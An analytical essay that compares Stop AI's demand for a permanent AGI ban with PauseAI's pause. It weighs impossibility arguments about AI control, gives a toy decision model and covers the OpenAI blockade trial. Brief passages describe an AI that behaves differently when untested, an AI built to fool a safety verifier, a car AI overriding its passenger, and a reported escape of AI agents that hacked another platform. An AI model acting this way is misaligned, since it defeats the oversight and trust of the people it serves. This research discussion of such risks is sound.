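Stop AI wants a new US federal agency to protect Americans from AI, and sets three conditions for its staff. They must not benefit from AI's development. They must understand the technology well enough to judge it without an AI company's help, because Stop AI thinks officials now depend on companies to report and explain their own work. And they "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve". Stop AI calls this condition the most important, because it expects anyone without that belief to fail to enforce a permanent ban.

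The first two conditions are common in regulation. Governments often bar officials from owning shares in the companies they oversee, and they hire engineers to inspect aircraft. The belief requirement is much less common. It is like requiring a drug regulator to employ only people who are sure that no drug can cure a certain disease. Such a regulator would be good at keeping useless drugs off the market but would struggle to recognize a cure.

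Stop AI has reason to worry about whom the agency hires. Most experts on advanced AI have worked for AI companies or hope to, and an agency full of optimists might approve one exception after another. Prosecutors also do not need to be neutral about whether the laws they enforce should exist. If the agency only enforced the ban, the belief requirement might do little harm beyond shrinking its hiring pool.

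The conditions for working at the agency would compromise any review of the ban. Suppose a mathematician published what looked like a method for controlling a superintelligence. The agency would be the obvious body to check it, but all of its staff would be required to believe that the method must fail. An official who found the method convincing would no longer qualify for the job. The agency could therefore never report that the control problem had a solution, even if it did.

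The compute caps would make such a discovery less likely. Researchers could not test a control method on a model like GPT-4, because companies would have destroyed every such model. Under the lower cap, they could not even test it on a network the size of LeNet-5. They would have to rely on theory, and the agency receiving their work would be required to reject it.

Congress could repeal a permanent ban, as it can any statute. A future Congress considering repeal would ask the government's experts for advice, and under Stop AI's belief requirement, they would all advise against repeal. The requirement would therefore do more to keep the ban in place than the word "permanent" would. It would also make the agency's advice less persuasive, because members of Congress would know that its staff could not have reached any other conclusion.

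PauseAI's pause could end if someone solved the control problem, but Stop AI's proposal works well only if the problem is impossible to solve. If it can be solved, people would give up whatever a safe AGI could have offered, such as the cancer cures that Stop AI mentions, and the government would have no official way to find out that the problem was solvable.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Stop AI's later statements are shorter and contain few of these details. In a press release for a July 2025 protest at OpenAI, Stop AI (2025) demanded a permanent ban on AGI and the closure of every project working towards it, including OpenAI. The release included no compute caps or ban on generated images or text. It listed Derek Allen as a third co-founder, alongside Reichstadter and Kirchner.

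Stop AI also defined AGI differently, quoting OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GPT-4 did not meet that standard, so a ban using this definition would have left it legal.

By January 2026, Stop AI had changed its target again, calling on its Bluesky profile for "a permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence" (Stop AI, 2026). Read literally, this would allow any AI that did not far exceed human abilities, including GPT-4 and even an AI that matched people at every task. Reichstadter and Kirchner had both left by then, so the new leaders may have narrowed the demand on purpose.

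A one-sentence profile is weak evidence of a new policy, though. Stop AI has always used these terms loosely, and it warned in its proposal that AGI could "quickly morph" into superintelligence. Anyone who believes that has good reason to ban AGI to prevent superintelligence. The new wording may reflect a change of emphasis, perhaps because "superintelligence" is easier for the public to fear than a technical abbreviation.

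Stop AI has also campaigned for less than a ban. According to Goldman, it joined a "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco in March 2026. As of July, the campaign demanded that the head of each major AI laboratory publicly promise to pause frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). This conditional pause would not be permanent or destroy any model. Stop AI can consistently support it as a first step, much as PauseAI once protested beside people who wanted no AGI at all.

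In November 2026, a website also using the name Stop AI, at an address ending in ".live", called for a march in support of a treaty. The proposal, the press release and the Bluesky profile all give a different address, ending in ".info", so the shared name is not enough to show that the same organisation called the march. A treaty would also be a new emphasis for the group, whose original plan for other countries relied on protest.

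### The plan for China and Russia

Stop AI planned to win in the United States first, by bringing 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest. It took that figure from research on campaigns against governments. It would then turn to China and Russia. If their governments ignored public opinion, Stop AI would help the Chinese and Russian people resist peacefully, and its members "should be prepared to die" in that effort. It wrote that it was looking for contacts in both countries and needed help.

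Stop AI started with the United States because, it wrote, all the companies leading the AI race were there. That was roughly true in August 2024 but harder to maintain by February 2025, after DeepSeek released V3. V3 met Stop AI's definition of the general-purpose models that governments should destroy, but an American ban would have had no legal force over it. Chinese developers could have continued while their strongest competitors closed.

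Reaching 3.5% of the population would also be difficult. That is about 12 million people in the United States, 49 million in China, and 5 million in Russia. Stop AI had not come close to the American figure by 2026.

Protest can work in China. In November 2022, people in many cities demonstrated against the government's strict Covid rules, and the government dropped most of them within weeks. But those rules had confined people to their homes, and the economy was suffering too, while superintelligence is a more distant grievance because nobody has built it yet. The police also detained some of the protesters. In Russia, the monitoring group OVD-Info counted more than 19,000 detentions at anti-war protests in 2022, and the war continued. Help from an American group could make things worse, because both governments could accuse the protesters of working for a foreign power.

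Stop AI responds to the fear of falling behind by citing a poll in which 67% of Americans supported limits on powerful models even at that risk. This is some evidence that American voters would accept a ban before China did. It is not evidence of what Chinese people want, and on that question Stop AI offers only its "faith that they will want what we want".

The timing is a problem even if that faith is justified. Stop AI feared that AGI might arrive within a year or two, yet it planned to build mass movements in three countries, starting the second and third only after the first had won. It offered a faster method for the United States, where it thought a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly blocking the doors of AI companies and data centres. That method depends on police and courts releasing protesters soon enough for them to come back.

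Stop AI's proposal would have been stronger if it had called on the American government, after banning AGI, to withhold advanced chips from countries that had not banned it and to offer them a treaty. The hardware tracking that Stop AI demands would have helped with this, but its proposal includes no negotiations, inspections abroad or sanctions.

### The two proposals side by side

For Stop AI, the table uses the demands in its full proposal, which are stricter than its later slogans. For PauseAI, it uses the group's 2025 limits and the veto the group added by 2026.

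| | Stop AI | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | All general-purpose AI, plus all AI-generated images, video, audio and text | Training and release of the most powerful general-purpose systems |
| Threshold | GPT-4's abilities or 10²⁵ FLOP at first, then 10¹² FLOP for any neural network | Approval above a set size, such as 1 billion parameters; a safety guarantee above 10¹² parameters, 10²⁵ FLOP or 86% on MMLU |
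| Existing models | Governments destroy general-purpose models and phase out smaller networks above the lower cap | Almost all stay legal |
| Duration | Permanent, whatever researchers discover | Until developers can build the systems safely and under democratic control, which may never happen |
| Who decides | A US agency whose staff must believe control is impossible; professions vote on AI tools in their own work | An international agency, with a veto for a large enough coalition of countries |

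## The argument that superintelligence can never be made safe

In its proposal, Stop AI argues for a permanent ban from two premises:

1. No experiment can show that an AGI will stay safe forever.
2. Nobody should build an AGI without proof that it will stay safe forever.
3. So nobody should ever build an AGI.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because experiments are only one way to prove something. Mathematicians have proved that there is no largest prime number, even though nobody could check every number. Stop AI would also have to show that no proof or engineering method could do what experiments can't, and its proposal contains no argument for this.

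There are two longer arguments that superintelligence can never be made safe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can fully predict, explain or control an advanced AI. The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, whom some accounts list as a founder of Stop AI, argue that even an AI with good goals would gradually evolve into something that destroys all biological life.

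### Whether anything is safe forever

Stop AI's first premise is true for a statistical reason. Suppose a system runs for n days without a disaster, and every day carries the same unknown risk. Testers can then be 95% confident only that the daily risk is below about 3/n. After a thousand days without a disaster, that limit would be about 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million such days, or about 8,200 years. Testers could run many copies at once, but the copies would share the same flaws, so a million copies running for three days would not amount to three million independent tests. An AI might also behave differently once it became more capable or realised that nobody was testing it.

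A requirement that a technology be "safe forever" would rule out bridges, vaccines and aircraft as well as superintelligence. Aviation regulators instead ask manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system would happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

Stop AI can reply that investigators learn from a plane crash and make the next aircraft safer, while nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Yampolskiy agrees, writing in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is a good reason to hold AI to a much higher standard than aircraft, but people have taken irreversible risks without certainty before. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists relied on calculations to judge whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, because they couldn't test that safely. But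 they understood nuclear reactions far better than anyone now understands how a large AI model reaches its decisions, so the case supports relying on theory only where the theory is good.

The requirement that an AI stay safe forever is also easier to meet if the risk keeps falling. With a constant 1% risk each year, the chance of a catastrophe within 300 years would be about 95%. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total for all future years would be under 2%. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a real impossibility proof would have to show that an AI could not go on modifying itself with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". Most published impossibility results show only that safety can't be guaranteed with certainty, which is much easier to prove.

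Stop AI's standard also counts against its own policy, because no experiment could show that a ban would last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect one to. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers "No", because researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to create AI, or someone would get around the rules. A ban that failed after a century would still have delayed superintelligence by a century. Stop AI could make that point in reply, but it supports a long delay, which PauseAI could accept.

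### Yampolskiy's limits on prediction, explanation and control

Yampolskiy begins with the burden of proof. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that he found no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem can be solved. That is a good reason to study the question, but weak evidence that control is impossible, since engineers have often built things before anyone proved that they could.

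*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues by contradiction that nobody can predict every decision a superintelligence will make. If a person could, that person could also make the same decisions, and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The proof assumes that the person works unaided. A weak chess player could predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, by running an identical copy. This shows that a person can predict a decision without being intelligent enough to make it. It doesn't solve the problem for a superintelligence, because running the copy might itself be dangerous.

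A bigger limitation is that safety depends mostly on outcomes. Yampolskiy acknowledges that Deep Blue's developers could not predict its individual moves but could predict that it would try to win. They could also guarantee that it would never move a rook diagonally, however well it played, because a few lines of code can reject illegal moves. Nobody has a similarly short set of rules that covers every way to harm people.

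In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that an advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations it could give. If a decision depends on billions of parameters, a complete explanation would be too long for anyone to follow, and a short one would leave out something that mattered. But this applies only to some decisions, and operators could refuse to act on any recommendation they did not understand, although they would lose much of the benefit of having a superintelligence.

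His argument about control starts with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. He distinguishes four ways the car might respond:

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has decided that exercise would do them good.

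Yampolskiy argues that none of these gives people both complete safety and complete control. To show that explicit control fails, he imagines ordering the AI to "Disobey!" The AI can't simply follow this order, because obeying it requires disobeying, and disobeying carries it out.

With delegated control, the AI is in charge. Yampolskiy considers Yudkowsky's early proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but objects that these improved people might have values that present-day people would reject, so the AI would be serving somebody else. Implicit and aligned control, which lie in between, trade some safety for some control. He concludes that "humanity is either protected or respected, but not both."

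The "Disobey!" paradox shows that no machine can follow every possible order, but a human servant couldn't follow it either, and failing to do so causes no harm. The trade-off is more serious. An AI ordered to do something dangerous must either refuse or cause harm. But people already accept such trade-offs. A lift that won't move when overloaded takes some control away from its passengers, and few would call it uncontrollable. Yampolskiy expects developers could find a balance by giving up some capability. He says such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that partial safety does not exist.

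Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines in a desired state. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that is as successful as possible must be a model of the system it regulates, and Yampolskiy doubts that people could model a superintelligence. Ashby also pointed out that a regulator that responds to errors can never be perfect, because it can't act until an error has occurred. A thermostat, for example, can't hold a room at exactly 20 degrees because it switches the heating on only after the room has cooled, but it still keeps the room comfortable. The comparison fails for AI if the first error could be fatal, so the strength of the argument depends largely on whether early errors would be small enough to correct.

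Finally, Yampolskiy quotes a proof that nobody can control every advanced AI in the world, because someone could copy a safe one, remove its safety features and distribute the result. That is a problem of policing people, and it would affect a ban as much as a pause, because someone who could secretly distribute an altered AI could also secretly distribute a banned one.

Haider also concludes that complete control is unattainable, using Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem among other results. But Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, a standard few engineers would expect any complicated machine to meet.

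### What the theorems about programs rule out

Many impossibility arguments about AI rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It covers questions about what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the letter X. If some programs do it and others don't, no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every possible program. Whether an AI will always behave safely is such a question.

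*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why no verifier can correctly judge the safety of every AI. A hostile programmer could put a copy of the verifier inside an AI and have the AI run it on its own code. The AI would do something harmful if the answer was "safe" and behave perfectly if the answer was "unsafe", so the verifier would be wrong either way.

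But engineers can build a program that is easy to check, rather than having to judge every possible program. No procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, yet anyone can see that a program which prints "hello" once and ends will stop. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should start with a few operations they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that keep the result safe. Developers could build an unlimited number of safe systems this way.

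They also propose a filter. A second program, the judge, would examine each of the AI's outputs and replace anything harmful with a harmless response. If both programs always finish running and the judge is always right, the combined system is safe.

However, someone would have to write the judge, and Melo and colleagues leave open how to put human values into code. If the AI proposed a new chemical for cleaning up oil spills, the judge would have to predict its effects on the oceans over decades, and might need to be as capable as the AI it was checking. Testing every input in advance isn't feasible either, because an input of just 1,000 bits, about 125 letters of text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values.

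A design that passes a safety check may also change later. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that an inspector could in principle verify one fixed system on fixed hardware. But an AI that rewrites its own code becomes a new program. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to this rewriting and proves that for some ways of rewriting, no procedure can tell for every program whether the next version will still be safe. Having a second AGI check the first doesn't help, because a third would have to check the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting guarantee of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

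This conclusion is too strong. Suppose a program prints the number 1, then replaces itself with a version that prints 2, then one that prints 3, and so on. What it computes never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that no version will ever print a negative number, since the first doesn't and each later version only adds one. A self-modifying system can therefore have a permanent guarantee if its designers restrict the changes it can make. They could, for example, require every new piece of code to come with a proof that it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method but treats it as a sacrifice of generality.

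An AI that could make only provably safe changes would probably improve more slowly than an unrestricted competitor, perhaps much more slowly, so companies would be tempted to drop the restriction. That is a good reason for regulation, but it doesn't show that a safe design is impossible. Gumbau Mezquita also says the theorem does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

Nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence from parts that have been proved safe. Developers of today's leading models train billions of parameters and then try to find out what the model has learned. The theorems don't rule out a design that someone could check, and PauseAI assumes that such a design may exist when it demands "provably safe AI". Until somebody produces one, the theorems give PauseAI and Stop AI equally good reason to oppose training a superintelligence.

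### Substrate needs convergence

Landry and Ellen's argument is about evolution rather than logic. They call it substrate needs convergence, a substrate being the physical material that something is made of. They accept for the sake of argument that developers have solved the control problem as most researchers understand it, and have built a superintelligence that wants what people want. They think it would kill everyone anyway. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo, who takes no position on whether the argument is right, sets it out in nine steps, which run roughly as follows:

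1. No system, however intelligent, can completely sense, model or steer the world around it.
2. A machine that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that it did not foresee.
3. Some of those effects will make parts of the machine grow more than it intended.
4. Natural selection favours these parts over the ones that serve the machine's original goals.
5. Holding them back would take more control than any system can have.
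6. The growing parts gradually replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Machines that can sustain themselves will outcompete living things.
9. So a superintelligence will eventually destroy all biological life, whatever goals it began with.

The "parts" can be pieces of code, robots, factories or connections between them, and none needs to have growth as a goal. If a change in some software happens to make factories produce more of the machines that run it, the change will spread. Petillo compares this to cancer, in which a few cells escape the immune system and multiply at the body's expense. The seventh step relies on facts such as the temperature at which chip manufacturers melt silicon, which is over 1,400 °C. People protect the environment partly because they would die without it, but a machine civilisation would not have that reason to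 protect it.

Nearly everyone in the discussion of Petillo's article agrees that the fifth step is the crux. Petillo supports it with an analogy, not a proof. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, because the molecules' random movements average out. But they can predict the paths of three bodies orbiting each other only for a limited time, because tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, even a superintelligence could not foresee and correct all of its own side effects.

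A superintelligence could correct many of its errors without foreseeing them. A heating system, for example, keeps a house warm by measuring the temperature and responding, without forecasting the weather. One commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* similarly objects that small errors don't have to add up. Engineers run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups, and a superintelligence should be better at this than people are.

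Another commenter replies with the example of Boeing, where two layers of safety procedures failed to prevent a door panel from coming off an aircraft in flight. The commenter concedes that control usually works, but says that with AI the number of unknown factors will never shrink, because the AI keeps learning. The Boeing example shows that control sometimes fails, but the fifth step requires it to fail more and more until nothing can repair the damage. Flying has instead become much safer over the decades.

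Biology also gives reason to doubt that more parts always mean less control. If they did, large animals would get far more cancer than small ones. An elephant has thousands of times as many cells as a mouse and lives many times longer, yet it is not more likely to die of cancer, because elephants have evolved better defences. A superintelligence could also copy its software exactly and reject altered copies, which would leave little variation for natural selection to act on. Defenders of the argument accept that digital copying is reliable, but they answer that a learning system has to keep changing its code, so it can't reject every change.

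Another objection is that the process would hardly matter to present policy if it took a billion years. Landry estimates that it would take less than 500 years, because machines can copy code instantly and build new hardware in months. A further objection is that a superintelligence that foresaw the danger might use those centuries to prevent it, or shut itself down if it cared about people and found that it could not. Defenders reply that by then it might have spread too widely to stop, and that the parts hardest to shut down would survive and multiply.

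A critic of Ellen's essay *The Control Problem* calls the argument a plausible scenario rather than a logical necessity, and points out that machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replies that the critic is imagining robots that decide where to build, whereas the argument is about changes that nobody decides on. That answers the point about the solar system but doesn't show that the scenario is logically necessary. When readers of Petillo's article asked for the proof of the fifth step, a defender replied that they would first have to learn an unfamiliar way of reasoning. That may be true, but readers can't be expected to accept a proof they haven't seen.

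The argument also covers fewer cases than its conclusion suggests. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of articles on the theory, it concerns AI that forms a completely self-sufficient machine ecosystem. It would not apply to a superintelligence that depended on people to run its power stations and chip factories. Even if the argument is right, governments could in principle avoid the danger by keeping people in charge of those industries, though this might be politically difficult to sustain for centuries while companies saved money by automating. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, makes no exception for AI that depends on people and predicts that any attempt to use AGI will eventually end all carbon-based life.

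### How likely people think a solution is

Estimates of the chance of solving the control problem vary widely. In one of the opinions that Yampolskiy collected, the researcher Tobias Baumann put the chance of successful alignment at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for other people's views. By alignment he meant only that an AI follows its operators' goals. Another writer gave humanity about a 1% chance of solving the problem within 20 years. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because only the second has a deadline.

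Yampolskiy does not put the chance of controllable AI at zero. He told Tamlyn Hunt, who wrote the Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, that safety research might raise it from 1% to perhaps 2%. His proofs rule out only perfect control, so they are consistent with a small chance of control that is good enough. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, told Hunt that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world". Hunt was more pessimistic than Yampolskiy and suggested odds of one or two in a trillion, but called for a global pause while people debated the matter, not a permanent ban.

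Yudkowsky is one of the best-known pessimists about AI, but he thinks the problem is solvable. In a remark that Yampolskiy quotes, he said that with 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure, he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances. In 2022 he wrote that researchers were not on course to succeed in time on the first critical try, but that he was not claiming success was impossible in principle. MIRI, which he co-founded, wants a halt that could last decades. If Anyone Builds It suggests that humanity does not need to delay superintelligence forever, because other technologies are also advancing. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that biotechnology in particular could make people intelligent enough to solve the problem.

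Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks early failures are weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. He also points out that because nobody wants to build an AI they can't control, a proof of impossibility would make it easier for countries to agree not to build one.

PauseAI takes no position on whether anyone will ever solve the problem, so its members can disagree completely about the chance of success and still support the same treaty. Stop AI has less room for disagreement, because a member who came to think safe AGI was likely would have little reason to support a permanent ban.

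That difference became public when a post defending Stop AI's barricades argued that AGI was over 99% likely to cause human extinction. PauseAI supporters objected to tying Stop AI to that claim. Another reader thought the argument for 99% took up too much of the post, leaving readers to work out for themselves why disruptive protest was worthwhile.

A campaign against AGI doesn't need an extinction estimate as high as 99%. A 5% chance would be reason enough to stop, and more people would find it believable. Near-certainty about extinction may also make violence seem justified to some people. Even if the 99% estimate were correct, it might not support a permanent ban, because it is a forecast about the present race, and the case for permanence depends on what researchers could achieve with unlimited time. Someone could think that AGI would almost certainly kill everyone if companies built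 it soon, but that careful researchers would make it safe within a century. Yudkowsky's position is close to this.

### A small model of the choice

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to see. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and neither group uses it. Let:

- s be the chance that safe superintelligence is possible
- d be the chance that, if it is possible, officials correctly recognise a safe system
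- B be the benefit of having one
- e be the chance that, if it is impossible, officials wrongly clear an unsafe system
- L be the loss if they do

A permanent ban brings neither the benefit nor the loss, so its value is zero. A pause brings an expected benefit of s·d·B and an expected loss of (1 − s)·e·L. It therefore beats a ban when:

s·d·B > (1 − s)·e·L

Suppose that s is 0.5, d is 0.8, B is 1 and L is 100. The expected benefit of the pause is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.4. If e is 0.01, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.01 × 100, or 0.5, so the ban is better. If e is 0.005, the expected loss is 0.25, so the pause is better. The two policies are equal when e is 0.008, meaning that officials would make a disastrous mistake once in 125 times.

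The highest tolerable chance of a mistake depends heavily on s. With the other numbers unchanged, it is:

| Chance that safe superintelligence is possible (s) | Highest e at which a pause is no worse than a ban |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2%, or about 1 in 14 |
| 50% | 0.8%, or 1 in 125 |
| 10% | 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100 |
| 1% | 0.008%, or about 1 in 12,400 |

Stop AI thinks there is almost no chance that superintelligence can be made safe, so it would prefer a pause only if the officials deciding what to approve were almost perfect. It also distrusts those officials, and would require agency staff to believe that control is impossible. Staff who believed this would be very unlikely to approve any system, safe or unsafe. PauseAI leaves open how likely it is that superintelligence can be made safe, and tries to reduce the chance of approving an unsafe system with an international agency and a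 veto for coalitions of countries.

Whether a pause is better than a ban can depend on which of PauseAI's two standards is used to end the pause. Suppose d is 0.9 and e is 0.01 under expert consensus, while requiring mathematical proof reduces d to 0.1 and e to 0.0001. If s is 0.5, consensus gives an expected benefit of 0.45 and an expected loss of 0.5, so the ban is better. Proof gives an expected benefit of 0.05 and an expected loss of 0.005, so the pause is better. A strict test can therefore make a pause worthwhile even if it would miss most safe systems. PauseAI would have a better answer to Stop AI if it committed to proof, though the pause would probably last much longer.

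The sizes of B and L are also open to dispute. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, thinks humanity could benefit immensely if it solved the control problem and got countries and companies to cooperate. Stop AI thinks no benefit could make up for extinction, which amounts to making L infinite. The ban is then the better choice whenever s is below 1 and e is above zero. But an infinite loss would also count against the ban if there were any chance that a safe superintelligence could prevent extinction from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic.

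The model understates the risk of a pause because it includes mistakes only where safe superintelligence is impossible. Officials could also approve an unsafe system in a world where a safe one was possible. If they were equally likely to do so, the pause's expected loss would be e·L. At an e of 0.005 that is 0.5, and the ban would be the better choice after all. The value of e also has to be the chance of an error over the whole pause. An agency with a 0.1% chance of error on each application would have about a 1% chance of at least one error after ten.

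The model also leaves out the costs of enforcement, the people who might die while waiting for AI-designed medicines, and the harm a dictator could do with a safe superintelligence. It assumes, too, that everyone obeys. Some developers might work in secret under a ban because they had no hope of approval. During a pause, companies might keep their staff and chips ready to resume, which would make it easier for them to cheat or to start again too soon.

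## The OpenAI blockades and the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI first tried its plan to block AI companies' doors in the autumn of 2024. On 12 September its members blocked the road in front of OpenAI at 1515 Third Street in San Francisco, and on 24 September and 21 October they blocked the entrance to the company's offices at 575 Florida Street. Stop AI gave these dates in an invitation to the trial of Kirchner and Reichstadter, which was due to begin on 6 January 2025, though the group expected the court to postpone it by a few weeks. No San Francisco jury heard a case against a Stop AI member until 2026, and the defendant was neither Kirchner nor Reichstadter.

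The group returned to Third Street on Saturday 22 February 2025, while the 2024 charges were still pending. A reporter for the public broadcaster KQED watched Kirchner announce through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked the chain. He then sat down in front of the door with several others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

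OpenAI called the police. According to *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, the San Francisco District Attorney's press release on the later verdict, the officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

### Why they blocked the doors

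Kirchner told the crowd that OpenAI "should not exist" if it was building something that it admitted could kill everyone, and that the protesters would use their bodies to try to prevent it. Stop AI described this method in its written proposal and predicted that a small group could stop AGI by repeatedly blocking doors. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat to people's lives. Kaufmyn later said that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what other people would do if they believed that.

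The February blockade stopped little, if any, work because OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday. A weekday blockade would have stopped more, but still not much, since one day is less than 0.1% of three years and the computers that train OpenAI's models are in data centres elsewhere.

The blockades worked better as publicity. Reichstadter said they had "gotten attention around the world", and the three defendants told KQED that they were going to trial to raise awareness, not to prove their innocence. They readily admitted to interfering with OpenAI's business. Stop AI looked forward to the first trial in history in which a jury of "normal people" would consider the threat of extinction from AI. But publicity was an awkward motive for their planned defence, which required them to show that blocking the doors was necessary to prevent a disaster.

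### The Altman subpoena and the delays

In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify while Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Altman had once said that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us", and the defendants wanted him to tell a jury about the danger. His lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial.

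The court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, a local news report from the day the trial opened. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that her lawyers hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the necessity defence. Without that defence, Altman's opinions about extinction would have been largely irrelevant to whether she had trespassed.

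Kirchner had disappeared after a threat to OpenAI's staff that the authorities linked to him. He missed the hearing on 21 November, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. The trial was due to start on 5 December, but Reichstadter was back in jail the evening before and was still being held without bond when it should have begun. A judge had ordered him to stay away from OpenAI's premises after an earlier arrest, but he announced on X that he would continue to protest and went back. The court moved the trial to 29 January 2026.

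The stay-away order was a bigger obstacle to Stop AI's method than the charges. After the 2024 arrests, Reichstadter and Kirchner were free to return to OpenAI's doors while they awaited trial, and they did. Once the order was in force, the police could jail Reichstadter for returning, before any jury had convicted him.

Kaufmyn stood trial alone. Reichstadter was free by then and appeared beside her on the steps of City Hall on the opening day. Gazetteer SF described him that day as "currently affiliated with Stop AI", although Morgan had reported his break with the group in 2025. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* describes Kaufmyn as the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, so no jury there had tried either man by the time of her sentence. It remains unclear whether prosecutors dropped the men's charges, settled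 them through a plea or left them open.

### The necessity defence

A defendant who pleads necessity admits the act but argues that it was justified because it was meant to prevent a greater and imminent harm. Under California's standard jury instructions, Kaufmyn would have had to prove six things:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
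2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed that the acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed the same.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

She would have had to show that each point was more likely true than not. The judge would first have had to decide whether there was enough evidence on every point for a jury to consider the defence. Protesters often fail at this stage. The animal-rights group Direct Action Everywhere compares taking animals from farms to breaking into a car to save a suffocating dog, but a California judge barred one of its activists, Wayne Hsiung, from using the defence (The Intercept, 2023).

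The dog in the car is also a useful comparison for the blockade. The dog may die within minutes, a passer-by may have no time to find the owner, and breaking the window ends the danger. The blockade is similar in some ways. Kaufmyn had done nothing to create the danger from AI, and her willingness to go to jail is good evidence that she sincerely believed the danger was real. Sitting in front of a locked door is a small harm compared with human extinction. Chaining a door could trap people in a fire, but that was unlikely at a closed office.

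Imminence is much harder to establish. For this defence, an emergency means harm in the immediate future, and Kaufmyn was talking about one to three years. She could have answered that the last chance to prevent a harm may come long before the harm itself. Someone who has swallowed a slow poison needs the antidote today, even if they would not die for a week. Stop AI believes there is a similar point of no return for AI, when it becomes better at AI research than the best human researchers.

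But then the defence needs evidence that this point was close on 22 February 2025. Reichstadter said of the days remaining that "we do not know which day will be the last". That uncertainty is a reasonable argument for a law against building AGI, but as a criminal defence it would excuse a blockade on any day until somebody proved AGI safe, which Stop AI thinks nobody can do.

The lack of a legal alternative is closely connected to imminence, because people have more time to use lawful methods when a harm is further away. The protesters had several lawful methods available. The police had just offered to let them protest on the sidewalk, and PauseAI had held a lawful protest at OpenAI a year earlier. California's legislature had also passed SB 1047 in August 2024, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes.

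Stop AI could reply that these methods had failed. The laboratories ignored the 2023 pause letter, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, five days after the first blockade on Florida Street. But campaigners still had lawful ways to make their case after these defeats. A year later the governor signed a weaker law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Campaigners won this law without blockades, though it fell far short of a ban.

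Another lawful route opened after the trial. Nagle (2026) reported in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that four non-profits sued in November to halt development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They filed the case under California's unfair competition law in San Francisco Superior Court, where Kaufmyn had stood trial. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident from July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked into another organisation's online platform. Stop AI did not have that evidence at the time of its blockade in February 2025, so the suit shows that campaigners can ask a court for a freeze, but not that they could have made a good case for one then.

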